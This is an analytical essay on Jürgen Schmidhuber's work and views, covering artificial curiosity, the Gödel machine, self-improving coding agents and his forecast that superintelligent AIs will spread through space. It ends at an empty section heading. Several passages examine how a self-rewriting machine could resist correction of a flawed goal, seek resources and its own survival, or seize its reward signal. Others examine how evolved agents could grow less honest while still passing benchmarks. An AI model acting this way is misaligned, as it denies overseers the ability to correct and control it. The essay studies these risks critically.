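# Jürgen Schmidhuber on superintelligence and AI risk, from the Gödel machine to today

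## Who Schmidhuber is and how artificial curiosity works

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963) is a German computer scientist who works on neural networks and on programs that improve themselves. He expects this work to produce superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Many researchers who expect the same thing also worry about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Schmidhuber thinks that outcome is unlikely. He bases part of his case on his own technical work, particularly a theory of curiosity that he began publishing around 1990.

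### Career

Schmidhuber's main goal since about age 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire, according to *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a biography from USI, the university in Lugano, Switzerland, where he was a professor until 2021. He explained why in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. As a boy, he wanted to have the largest possible effect on the world, and an AI smarter than he was could solve the problems he could not. By his account, he already thought then that it could also colonize the universe, which he considered infeasible for humans. He has raised the same idea in interviews.

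His 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich was a first attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself, including the part of it that makes the improvements. Schmidhuber started from genetic programming, which makes variants of programs, tests them, keeps the ones that score best and repeats. Somebody still has to write the procedure that makes the variants. In the thesis, a higher level of evolution produced better versions of that procedure, a further level did the same for the level below it, and so on. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, calls these the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. He credits I. J. Good with the informal idea of an "intelligence explosion" two decades earlier, and says computing cost about a hundred million times as much in 1987 as it does today.

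The thesis argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, because learners need many strategies suited to different contexts. Thirty years later, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said he had believed since the 1970s and 80s that the essence of intelligence fits into about ten lines of pseudocode. The two views are compatible if the ten lines are meant to find the many strategies, which is roughly what he has bet on in all his work on the subject, including curiosity.

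What made him famous was something more modest. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as speech or text. It is a recurrent network, meaning that its connections loop back, so that what it received earlier affects how it handles what comes next. Older recurrent networks were bad at linking events many steps apart, because the training signal faded on its way back through the steps. LSTM keeps the signal alive. Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter published the best-known paper on it in 1997, and two decades later it was everywhere. According to the Scientific American essay, by 2017 it handled speech recognition on some two billion Android phones and 4.5 billion translations a day at Facebook. (Language models have since largely moved to another design, the transformer.)

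The success of LSTM won Schmidhuber an audience for his other ideas. The essay opens with his boyhood plan, then moves from that success in phones and translation to robot factories in the asteroid belt a few paragraphs later. LSTM is good evidence that he can see early what will work in machine learning, but it isn't evidence about how a superintelligence would treat people.

He has been scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, since 1995. KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, appointed him director of its AI initiative from October 2021. In September 2026 he took a third post, as chief scientific advisor to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), says he will help guide the company's new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which was the topic of his 1987 thesis.

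### Rewarding the model's mistakes

Schmidhuber says in the 2017 essay that LSTM on its own needs a teacher, meaning examples labeled with the right answers. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no teacher. It may have a reward to collect, but rewards can be rare. If a robot scores a point only when it finds its charging station, it has nothing to learn from until it finds the station by chance, which will take many tries.

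Artificial curiosity supplies a second reward in the meantime. The general idea is to reward an AI for finding data that its world model can learn from. The world model predicts what the AI's environment will do next, and a controller chooses the AI's actions. The controller learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards those that bring higher rewards.

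In the version of 1990, one round goes like this. The controller picks an action. The world model predicts what the sensors will report next. The environment responds, and the system measures how far off the prediction was. That error is the controller's reward. Then the world model trains on its mistake, so the same action in the same place will produce a smaller error next time, and with it a smaller reward. The controller drifts off to places where the model still does badly. Schmidhuber called this drift boredom. (One network gains exactly where the other fails, a contest that he later put forward as the ancestor of generative adversarial networks.)

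The scheme fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose the environment contains a coin-tossing machine, and the model predicts 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its best prediction is always 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each toss, so the controller receives a reward of 0.25 per toss forever. The reward from anything learnable shrinks as the model masters it. Eventually the coin offers the most reward, and the agent keeps watching it.

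Schmidhuber soon saw a problem with his 1990 design. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) notes that a controller of this kind will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable, although this cannot improve the model. A pattern too complicated for the model to learn has the same effect as a coin toss, since the error stays high in both cases. The 1990 design assumed that the model would improve wherever it was wrong, and Schmidhuber (2008) concedes in *Driven by Compression Progress* that this was optimistic.

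### Rewarding improvement

The fix is to base the reward on the change in the error, not its size. In the 1991 system, another network, called the confidence module, learns to estimate how wrong the world model will be in each situation. After every observation the system updates this estimate, and the controller's reward is the old estimate minus the new one. In the coin example, the estimated error settles at 0.25, so the estimate stops changing and the reward falls to zero. Where the model is learning, the estimate keeps dropping, and the controller is rewarded for each drop.

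Rewarding the agent for improvement rather than error also leads it to learn in a sensible order. The size of an error doesn't show whether something is easy or hard to learn. When improvement is rewarded, the agent favours whatever its model can learn fastest at its present level, and leaves harder material until the easy gains run out.

Schmidhuber's colleague Reiner Wahnsiedler tried the method in a small artificial world of 100 states, where some reactions followed fixed rules and others were random. The test measured how well the model learned to predict the rule-governed reactions. With curiosity, its error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent soon found the states where there was something to learn and stayed with them. I would treat the tenfold figure with caution.

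Random exploration is a weak baseline, and the test environment was tiny. Testing the repair itself would have required a comparison with the 1990 agent, which the paper does not report.

### Counting the bits saved

The later papers restate the idea in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well can also store data in less space, since it only has to record the places where its predictions fail. Schmidhuber's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, which replaces a huge table of observations of falling apples with a few symbols.

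Let C(model, history) be the number of bits it takes to reproduce everything the agent has observed so far with the help of a given model. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, counts both the bits that describe the model and the bits that correct its errors, so a model cannot look clever by simply memorizing the data. The curiosity reward is then

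curiosity reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

where the new model is the old one after some learning. In an interview with Inverse, Schmidhuber called this difference the "fun" that the network has. The history has to be the same in both terms. If each model faced different data, an agent could walk into a dark room, where there is almost nothing to encode, and book the easier data as progress.

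In an example from the 2010 paper, blue boxes contain white noise and red boxes contain a geometric pattern new to the agent. We can add numbers to the example by assuming that any box's contents initially take 100 bits to record.

| | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box (noise) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Red box, while the model learns the pattern | 100 | 60 | 40 |
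| The same red box, once learned | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The total reward is the same however the learning is spread out. If the model gets from 100 bits to 75 and later from 75 to 60, the agent earns 25 and then 15, which is 40 again. The agent can't gain extra reward by forgetting the pattern and relearning it, because it loses the 40 it earned when the model goes back up to 100 bits. A given learner can therefore get only a fixed amount of reward from a given box.

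The next red box holds a new pattern, though. The controller has to learn a simple policy, to open the next unopened red box, and it can learn this from past rewards. Curiosity in this sense leads the agent to places it has never visited, if they resemble places where learning went well.

The formula requires testing two models on a whole lifetime of data, which takes longer as the lifetime goes on, so the systems Schmidhuber's group built from 1990 to 2002 looked at only parts of the history and approximated the rest. The reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it, and it shrinks as the model learns, so what earns the controller a reward keeps changing. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the best behaviour under those conditions. The 2008 paper turns to idealized designs to get a guarantee, among them Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself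 only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber says the formula also explains much outside computing, including why people tire of a song they have just heard ten times, why they dislike one that sounds like noise to them, and why babies, physicists and comedians do what they do. The 2008 paper offers little evidence for such a broad claim. It cites one study, in which a related measure predicted some shifts of human visual attention better than certain alternatives, and a few anecdotes, such as the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle. It also proposes the obvious experiment, asking people whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest, but does not report running it. Engineers can use the theory to build agents without such evidence, but a law about what any intelligent being finds interesting requires it.

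### What a curious agent is after

A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes and so defines what a system is trying to achieve. In the 2008 paper, the agent's utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Each reward has two parts, which in the simplest case are added together. The external part comes from the environment or a teacher, and is negative for hitting a wall, for example, or positive for reaching a set goal. The other part is the curiosity reward. Schmidhuber presents curiosity largely as a help with external tasks, on the assumption that understanding the world will be useful later. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

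If the external reward is set to zero, the agent has no assigned task. It still looks for whatever its model cannot yet compress but soon could, and devises experiments to get there. In the 2017 essay, Schmidhuber describes such AIs as inventing their own goals, like children at play. That is a fair description of the agent's tasks, which nobody can list in advance because they depend on what it already knows. But the agent picks those tasks to serve a rule that humans wrote, that learning progress is good, so the description fits its underlying aim less well.

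The agent's interest in any particular object is temporary. Once its model has found all the regularity it can in an object, the object yields no more reward, however intricate or beautiful it may be. The agent can also lose interest well before that point, because Schmidhuber has it drop anything that would take more effort to compress than the alternatives. It therefore leaves a half-understood object as soon as it can learn faster elsewhere. Schmidhuber later applied this idea to humans as objects of study for superintelligent AIs.

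The curiosity reward counts bits saved. It doesn't depend on what happens to an object during the experiments or afterward, so an agent that has lost interest in an object may still damage it. If the designers want to protect something from the agent, they have to include that in the external part of the reward.

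## The Gödel machine and self-improving AI

The curious agent of 1991 could improve its world model but not its learning procedure, which its programmers had fixed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine with no such fixed part. It may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents the design as a formal version of Good's intelligence explosion. The design is mathematical, and the paper, which he revised until 2006, reports no experiments.

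### From axioms to a rewrite

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. The problem solver deals with the environment, and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements. The machine has a single life of T time steps, and its utility, like the curious agent's, is the reward it can still expect:

u(state, environment) = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

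Here r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the expected value. Designers can use a different formula, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs premises, which its designers supply as axioms. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory. Others state the computing resources each instruction uses, which inputs count as reward, and what the designers know about the environment, which may be only that it belongs to some broad class. The axioms also include the rules of probability, the utility function, and a description of the machine's initial software, including the axioms themselves. The machine can hold this complete description of itself because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

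The proof searcher tries programs that generate proofs. Each program can store a candidate rewrite in memory and build a proof about it. The program can extend the proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something the machine has observed, so the proof can't contain a false step as long as the axioms are true. The searcher works in rounds, doubling the available time each round and giving shorter programs a larger share of it.

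The search succeeds when a proof ends in a target theorem. This is the statement that switching to the candidate rewrite now has higher utility than continuing to search:

u[s(t₁) with switch = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switch = 0, Env(t₁)]

In this formula, s(t₁) is the machine's internal state at time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment, and the switch is a single bit in memory. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit to 1 and transfers control to the rewrite, which may then replace everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

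Suppose the candidate change would make a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine only has to prove whether its expected reward is larger with or without the change. It does not have to calculate the two values, which might be hopeless. Schmidhuber suggests that the proof may be easy, since installing the faster routine takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

### What the theorem guarantees

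According to Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, once the machine has proved a target theorem, running the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This assumes a utility function that can be written down formally and a consistent set of axioms, meaning one from which no contradiction follows. The result addresses the concern that taking the first rewrite that passes is shortsighted because a better one might turn up later.

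The proof is short. With the switch at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the formula already includes the reward from every rewrite it would find later. If waiting for a better rewrite would earn more reward, the right-hand side would be larger and the target theorem would be false. Similar reasoning applies to the danger that one rewrite leads to a disastrous one later. The left-hand side counts rewards to the end of the machine's life, so it already includes the damage.

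Consistent axioms can still be false. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful without contradicting itself. A rewrite is also "globally optimal" only relative to those that this particular searcher would have found with its remaining time and memory. The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so stays as good as its initial problem solver.

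### What happens to the goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. Schmidhuber points out that it will do so only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. It can't switch to a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it evaluates the switch with its current function.

This keeps the goal stable but doesn't make it a good one. The theorem holds for any utility function that someone can formalize, including one that is terrible for people. If the designers discover a mistake in the function, the machine has no reason to let them correct it unless the correction scores well under the mistaken function. Schmidhuber himself has raised much the same objection, with two co-authors. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) are skeptical about the safety of proof-based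 systems because such a system might optimize itself perfectly for a flawed utility function.

The design preserves the machine's goal but not necessarily its intelligence. In some environments, Schmidhuber writes, a machine maximizes reward "by becoming dumb". If the task is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting. But the machine receives reward as an input signal, so an environment where it could take control of the signal's source might well be one of them. A Gödel machine keeps exploring only if exploring increases its expected reward or its designers have written curiosity into the utility function.

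A Gödel machine may also improve its hardware. Schmidhuber imagines one with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster computers "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment", because it has proved that this will increase its total reward. Nobody has to program it to seek resources, since faster computers help with a great many goals. Nobody has to program it to seek survival either, since the utility formula allows for actions that lengthen its life, and a longer life leaves more time to collect reward. Humans' need for the same resources affects the calculation only if it affects the machine's utility.

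### The price of proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The benefit of some rewrites may be unprovable too, in which case the machine won't make them. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much either where no proof exists. But engineers often adopt changes that did well in tests, without proof that they help. A Gödel machine can also use test results, since it can record observations as theorems, but it must still prove from them that switching to the new code is better, and its axioms must be rich enough to allow that proof.

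The proof search could also be very slow. Schmidhuber proves that the initial searcher needs at most a constant factor more time than the fastest proof-generating program. The factor is one divided by that program's share of the search time. In a language with ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long would start with a share of 1 in 10²⁰, so the factor could be about 10²⁰. The machine can speed up its own searcher, which is a large part of the design's appeal, but it has to use the slow initial searcher to find the proof that justifies the first speed-up.

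Better theorem provers would shorten the search for proofs, but they would not supply true axioms about the world. Bas Steunebrink, who worked with Schmidhuber on implementing Gödel machines, raises this problem in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. He says designers cannot fully describe the environment or foresee where an agent will end up, so a proof made for a controlled setting may not apply elsewhere.

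### Trusting a copy of itself

Another difficulty is logical and would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that build successors much like themselves, with the same goals, in a repeating pattern. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

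Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is good. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can inspect the successor's code and prove that it will act only on proofs in T. But to conclude that the successor will act well, the agent must also prove, within T, that whatever T proves is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. For any statement φ:

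if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

If T proved the principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can't do that, so the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Letting the agent assume the principle makes things worse. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either outcome meets its goal, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

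Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle stops Gödel machines too. The target theorem compares switching with carrying on, and a machine that carries on will act on whatever it proves later. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could later "prove" that any action was worthwhile, and it might happen to pick the best possible one. Since it can't rule that out, it can't prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on. The argument is a sketch in a simplified model of the machine. If it is right, the machine can't justify even a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine, so it never rewrites itself and the optimality theorem has no rewrites to apply to.

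There are partial ways around the obstacle. An agent can use a stack of formal systems in which each one proves that the one below is trustworthy, but an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of systems that allows unlimited rewrites, but it works for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their proof to Gödel machines.

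Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. Schmidhuber had remarked in the original paper that probabilistic settings avoid certain consistency problems, but he did not develop the point. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the button problem came back in one probabilistic system.

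Schmidhuber's closest thing to a reply seems to be his 2016 paper with Steunebrink and Thórisson. It cites the papers by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and by Fallenstein and Soares, but treats "proof-theoretical issues" as a distraction from the question of where good rewrites come from. Schmidhuber, Steunebrink and Thórisson would rather educate a system through experience and test how well it understands the material, an approach that gives up on proof and leaves the problem unsolved.

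Yudkowsky wants something like proof because a system that improves itself many times takes a risk each time. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a hundred rewrites safely is about 37 percent. A proof from true axioms removes that risk at each step, while a good test result leaves some of it.

### Testing instead of proving

Schmidhuber had relied on testing before he turned to proofs. In the 1990s, his success-story algorithm let a program modify itself and from time to time undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. Two recent systems named after the Gödel machine also use tests.

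In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, an extra tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. So they let the agent try a change, and then they measure the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made of a language model, a command line and a file editor. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it does well it moves on to larger sets of up to 200. Every version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent on one benchmark had two such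 lower-scoring versions among its ancestors.

After 80 rounds, the agents had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. Two comparison runs did worse, one in which a fixed agent made all the changes and one without an archive. The gains also carried over to language models that the system had not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in open-source Python software, rose from 19 to 59.5 percent.

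The approach assumes that an agent that scores well on coding tasks is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, shows that this is only weakly true. Some high-scoring agents have poor descendants, and some mediocre agents have successful ones. The system, first presented in October 2025, therefore rates each agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 13 of 20. A has the better individual score, but B and its descendants have passed 17 of 30 tests, compared with 14 of 30 for A and its descendants, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent.

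| System | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% |

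The two teams used different language models, so the table does not show which method is better. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods from the same starting point on 60 tasks, their own scored 56.7 percent and the Darwin version 53.3 percent. That is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since their method used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin version used 1,231. "Human-level" in the paper's subtitle means that the agent's design matches the best human-engineered designs. On a related benchmark, the agent scored 57.3 percent with GPT-5, while the best officially checked human design scored 56.7 percent with a different model.

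Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with exact information about how well each agent's descendants would turn out could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent counts. Schmidhuber's 2003 machine had a single lifetime and had to use resources to find its proofs, which made its problem hard. The real system has only estimates of how descendants will turn out, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

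It also lacks the Gödel machine's protection of its goal. Because a benchmark score measures coding, a rewrite that made an agent less honest or careful could still pass every test. Zhang and colleagues warn that such flaws could grow over the generations. They ran everything in sandboxes (closed-off environments on a computer) with time limits and restricted network access. They also kept a full record of changes, and found no sign of harmful behavior. Wang and colleagues used sandboxes too, reasoning that an agent able to rewrite itself may change in unexpected ways.

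*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding to tasks such as grading olympiad-level mathematics. Its agents began to measure their own performance and store knowledge for later generations without being told to. Safeguards that depend on knowing in advance what an agent will change would be hard to apply to such a system.

### From software to hardware

In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber writes that cheaper computing has made self-improving software practical. He reserves the term "true" recursive self-improvement for systems that can change their own code, including their learning algorithm, in any computable way. The Darwin and Huxley versions don't meet this definition because they rewrite the tools and instructions around a language model but leave the model unchanged.

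Schmidhuber adds that "full" self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. In the 2003 paper, building faster computers was one thing a Gödel machine might do, but he now treats it as a requirement. This matters for risk because factories take time to build and are hard to hide, so if progress depends on them, people have longer to notice a problem and step in. But a system could become dangerous well before its improvement was "full", and his definition sets no limit on how capable software can become on existing chips.

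Schmidhuber has a new post at Sakana AI, where several of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers worked. The company's announcement traces that system back to his 1987 thesis. The company now plans to build AI systems that rewrite their own code and interact with the physical world, using world models to simulate the consequences of an action before they take it. Simulation could prevent some accidents if the model predicts those consequences correctly. Sandboxes would help less because they contain only what happens inside a computer.

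## The forecast: AIs spread through space and lose interest in humans

Schmidhuber expects machines that improve their own software and hardware to outgrow the Earth. He puts the turning point at around 2040 and calls it Omega, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He derives the date from the intervals between major past events, which he says shrink by a constant factor, so that the events converge on a definite point in time.

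### Counting down to 2040

Schmidhuber first applied the idea to computing in *The New AI* (2003). The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage conceived of a programmable computer about two centuries later, Gödel founded theoretical computer science about a century after that, and Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web roughly half a century later, in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, the next should last 25 years, the one after it 12.5, and so on. The infinite series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50 years, so the revolutions converge on 2040. Schmidhuber called this a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking".

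Three years later, Schmidhuber (2006) extended the pattern to all of human history in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. The paper measures time in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans start to spread from Africa 2⁹ = 512 lifetimes before Omega. Hunters get the bow and arrow at 2⁸ lifetimes, farming begins at 2⁷, and writing begins at 2⁶. The halving continues to the personal computer and the Web, half a lifetime before Omega.

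Schmidhuber's current version starts with the Big Bang and divides by four. It appears in his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022, last revised in December 2025).

| Years before Omega, by exact division | His figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | 13.8 billion | Big Bang |
| 3.45 billion | 3.5 billion | Life on Earth |
| 863 million | 900 million | Mobile, animal-like life |
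| 216 million | 220 million | Mammals |
| 54 million | 55 million | Primates |
| … | … | … |
| 13,160 | 13,000 | Farming, first settlements |
| 3,290 | 3,300 | Population explosion of the Iron Age |
| 823 | 800 | Guns and rockets in China |
| 206 | 200 | Industrial revolution |
| 51 | 50 | End of the Cold War, World Wide Web |
| 13 | 13 | Cheap AIs with the power of a human brain |

Five more steps, from the first hominids to behaviorally modern humans, come between the primates and farming. Schmidhuber puts the last row at about 2029, although 13 years before 2040 is 2027.

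### Who chooses the events

The divisions are correct, but Schmidhuber also chose the events, and his two lists don't agree. Farming begins 128 lifetimes, or 10,240 years, before Omega in the 2006 list, and about 13,000 years before it in the later one. The dates differ by more than a quarter, though he allows each an error of only about 10 percent. The later list also omits writing, which in 2006 he called the most important invention of recorded history and matched to a date 5,120 years before Omega. Dividing by four gives no date near that, so the later list includes the Iron Age instead. Schmidhuber says he also tried thirds and fifths and that only quarters seem to work, but in 2006 halves worked too.

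Hits are also easier to get than they look. On a timeline where each division by four is a step of equal length, a margin of 10 percent either side of every mark covers about a seventh of the line. If a historian can think of 15 important events for each step, scattered at random, at least one will land inside the margin nine times out of ten. Fifteen isn't many for the period from 13,000 to 3,300 years ago, which includes the wheel, bronze, writing and the first cities.

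The year 2040 itself depends on very little of this. If Omega moved to 2100, every mark from the Big Bang down to the Iron Age would shift by less than 2 percent, so those marks are no evidence for one date over the other. Only the last few rows, which cover the most recent events, can help decide between the two dates. Schmidhuber (2007) remarks about his own field in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

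Schmidhuber has raised some good objections himself. In the 2006 paper, he points out that he very much wants to witness Omega and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040, so he might notice the patterns that suit him. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who dates printing in Europe to about 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. This historian would conclude that history was going to converge around 1540.

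He also suggests that the pattern may come from how people remember history. Perhaps societies devote as much memory to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to the period from four to eight, although the second is twice as long. If history books give each period one chapter, history will seem to speed up towards the reader's own time, whenever that is. Schmidhuber (2012) still raised this possibility in an update of the paper, but in the 2025 revision he only advises treating it all with some skepticism.

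Memory explains the Big Bang version less well, since geologists date the first mammals from rocks. But most of the early rows are steps in human ancestry, and a family tree that traces one species' ancestry gets more detailed close to that species.

The pattern has had one real test. In 2003 and 2006 Schmidhuber expected the next radical change by 2015. Deep learning took off in those years, so he can fairly claim to have got the timing right. But in *The New AI* he was confident that the upheaval, if it came, would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. Instead, it came from neural networks running on much cheaper hardware.

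The predicted dates before Omega have changed along with the series. In the 2007 paper, the first was around 2020, when Schmidhuber expected many computers to have more raw power than a human brain. The second was around 2030, and he wondered if practical Gödel machines would then set off a runaway evolution of "superminds". The next date is now 2029. To his credit, he has kept Omega at about 2040 for more than twenty years instead of pushing it back as it came closer.

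### From Mercury to the edge of the galaxy

Even if the pattern is genuine, it would need a cause, and Schmidhuber's candidate for the years around Omega is machines that build copies of themselves. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a 2024 interview with Tian Siqi for the Chinese outlet Jazzyear, he uses a 3D printer to explain why such machines are difficult to make. The printer can print some of its own parts, but people still have to mine and refine the raw material, screw the parts together and fix whatever breaks. Once robots can learn to operate all the machines that people now operate, a society of robots could do all of this work and then build improved copies. Schmidhuber expects strong commercial pressure to create such a society, because its owners would become very rich.

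Schmidhuber thinks AIs would soon spread into space, which is hostile to people but suits robots built for it. In the 2025 revision he suggests starting on the Moon, where gravity is weak and there is no oxygen to corrode metal, and moving on to Mercury, which has plenty of heavy metals and intense sunlight. Electromagnetic launchers would throw Mercury's material into space, where machines would turn it into factories, mirrors and spacecraft. Some of the spacecraft might be huge rotating cylinders with artificial gravity for humans to live in.

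Schmidhuber gave the best-known version of the forecast in a talk at a WIRED conference in 2016. He predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and the colonization of the galaxy "a few million years later". Futurism misdated the colonization in its headline, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*.

By 2017 he had shortened the second figure, predicting in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* and in his Scientific American essay that AIs would fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He keeps that figure in the 2025 revision, where he also predicts that the first machines will arrive in space "soon" and that filling the rest of the reachable universe will take a few tens of billions of years.

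The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so the machines would have to average about 3 percent of the speed of light to cross it in 3 million years, or a third of the speed of light to cross it in 300,000, including stops to build. Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel as radio signals, at light speed, but something slower has to carry the first receiver to each destination. He admits in the essay that this will take considerable time.

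If expansion is that quick, an older civilization should have filled the galaxy long ago. Schmidhuber has thought about this since he was a boy. He once suspected that the dark voids between clusters of galaxies were colonies using up the starlight, and later that dark matter was hidden AI civilizations, but he gave up both ideas. He now thinks Earth may be the first planet in our light cone, the region whose light could have reached us, to start such an expansion. That would explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, but we would also see none if expansion were much harder than he supposes, or if civilizations tended to collapse before expanding.

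### The indifference argument

Schmidhuber finds this forecast reassuring for people. He has made the argument many times, with small changes, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Almost all the matter and energy that an AI could use lies away from Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.
2. AIs that set their own goals will want matter and energy to build more and bigger AIs, so most of them will leave.
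3. Agents are mainly interested in others who share their goals, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against.
4. Superintelligent AIs will share goals with one another much more than with humans, so they will mostly attend to one another.
5. Being smarter than another species is no reason to exterminate it. Humans are smarter than ants, and there are still ants everywhere.

Schmidhuber states the last three steps most clearly in his 2017 interview with BCG. He says that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He adds that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people.

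The second step doesn't depend only on what AIs want. Schmidhuber writes in the 2025 revision that AIs that stay away from the big resources won't have much impact, so the future will be shaped by those that left Earth. This is a sensible argument about most AIs, but it gives no assurance about the rest. If a few very capable AIs stay on Earth, people's safety depends on them.

In another 2017 interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he seems to contradict the fourth step. The two interviews are consistent if curious AIs are interested in people at first and become indifferent once they have learned what they can from them. In the 2025 revision he adds that some curious AIs will want to protect life, at least until they fully understand it.

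Curiosity would protect humans only while it lasted, and a superintelligence might lose it quickly. Being curious about a creature also doesn't make anyone kind to it. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether AIs can learn morals, he compared them to children, whom adults punish for burning ants with a lens. But burning ants is also a way of experimenting on them. Children stop because someone bigger makes them, and nobody would have that power over a superintelligence.

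The interviewer also asked whether humans could die out as the Neanderthals did. Schmidhuber said no, and pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are lots of frogs. Frogs are a weak example, since amphibians are the most threatened class of vertebrates. He then conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. This undermines the fifth step, because nobody wanted to exterminate those species.

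### What he said in 2011

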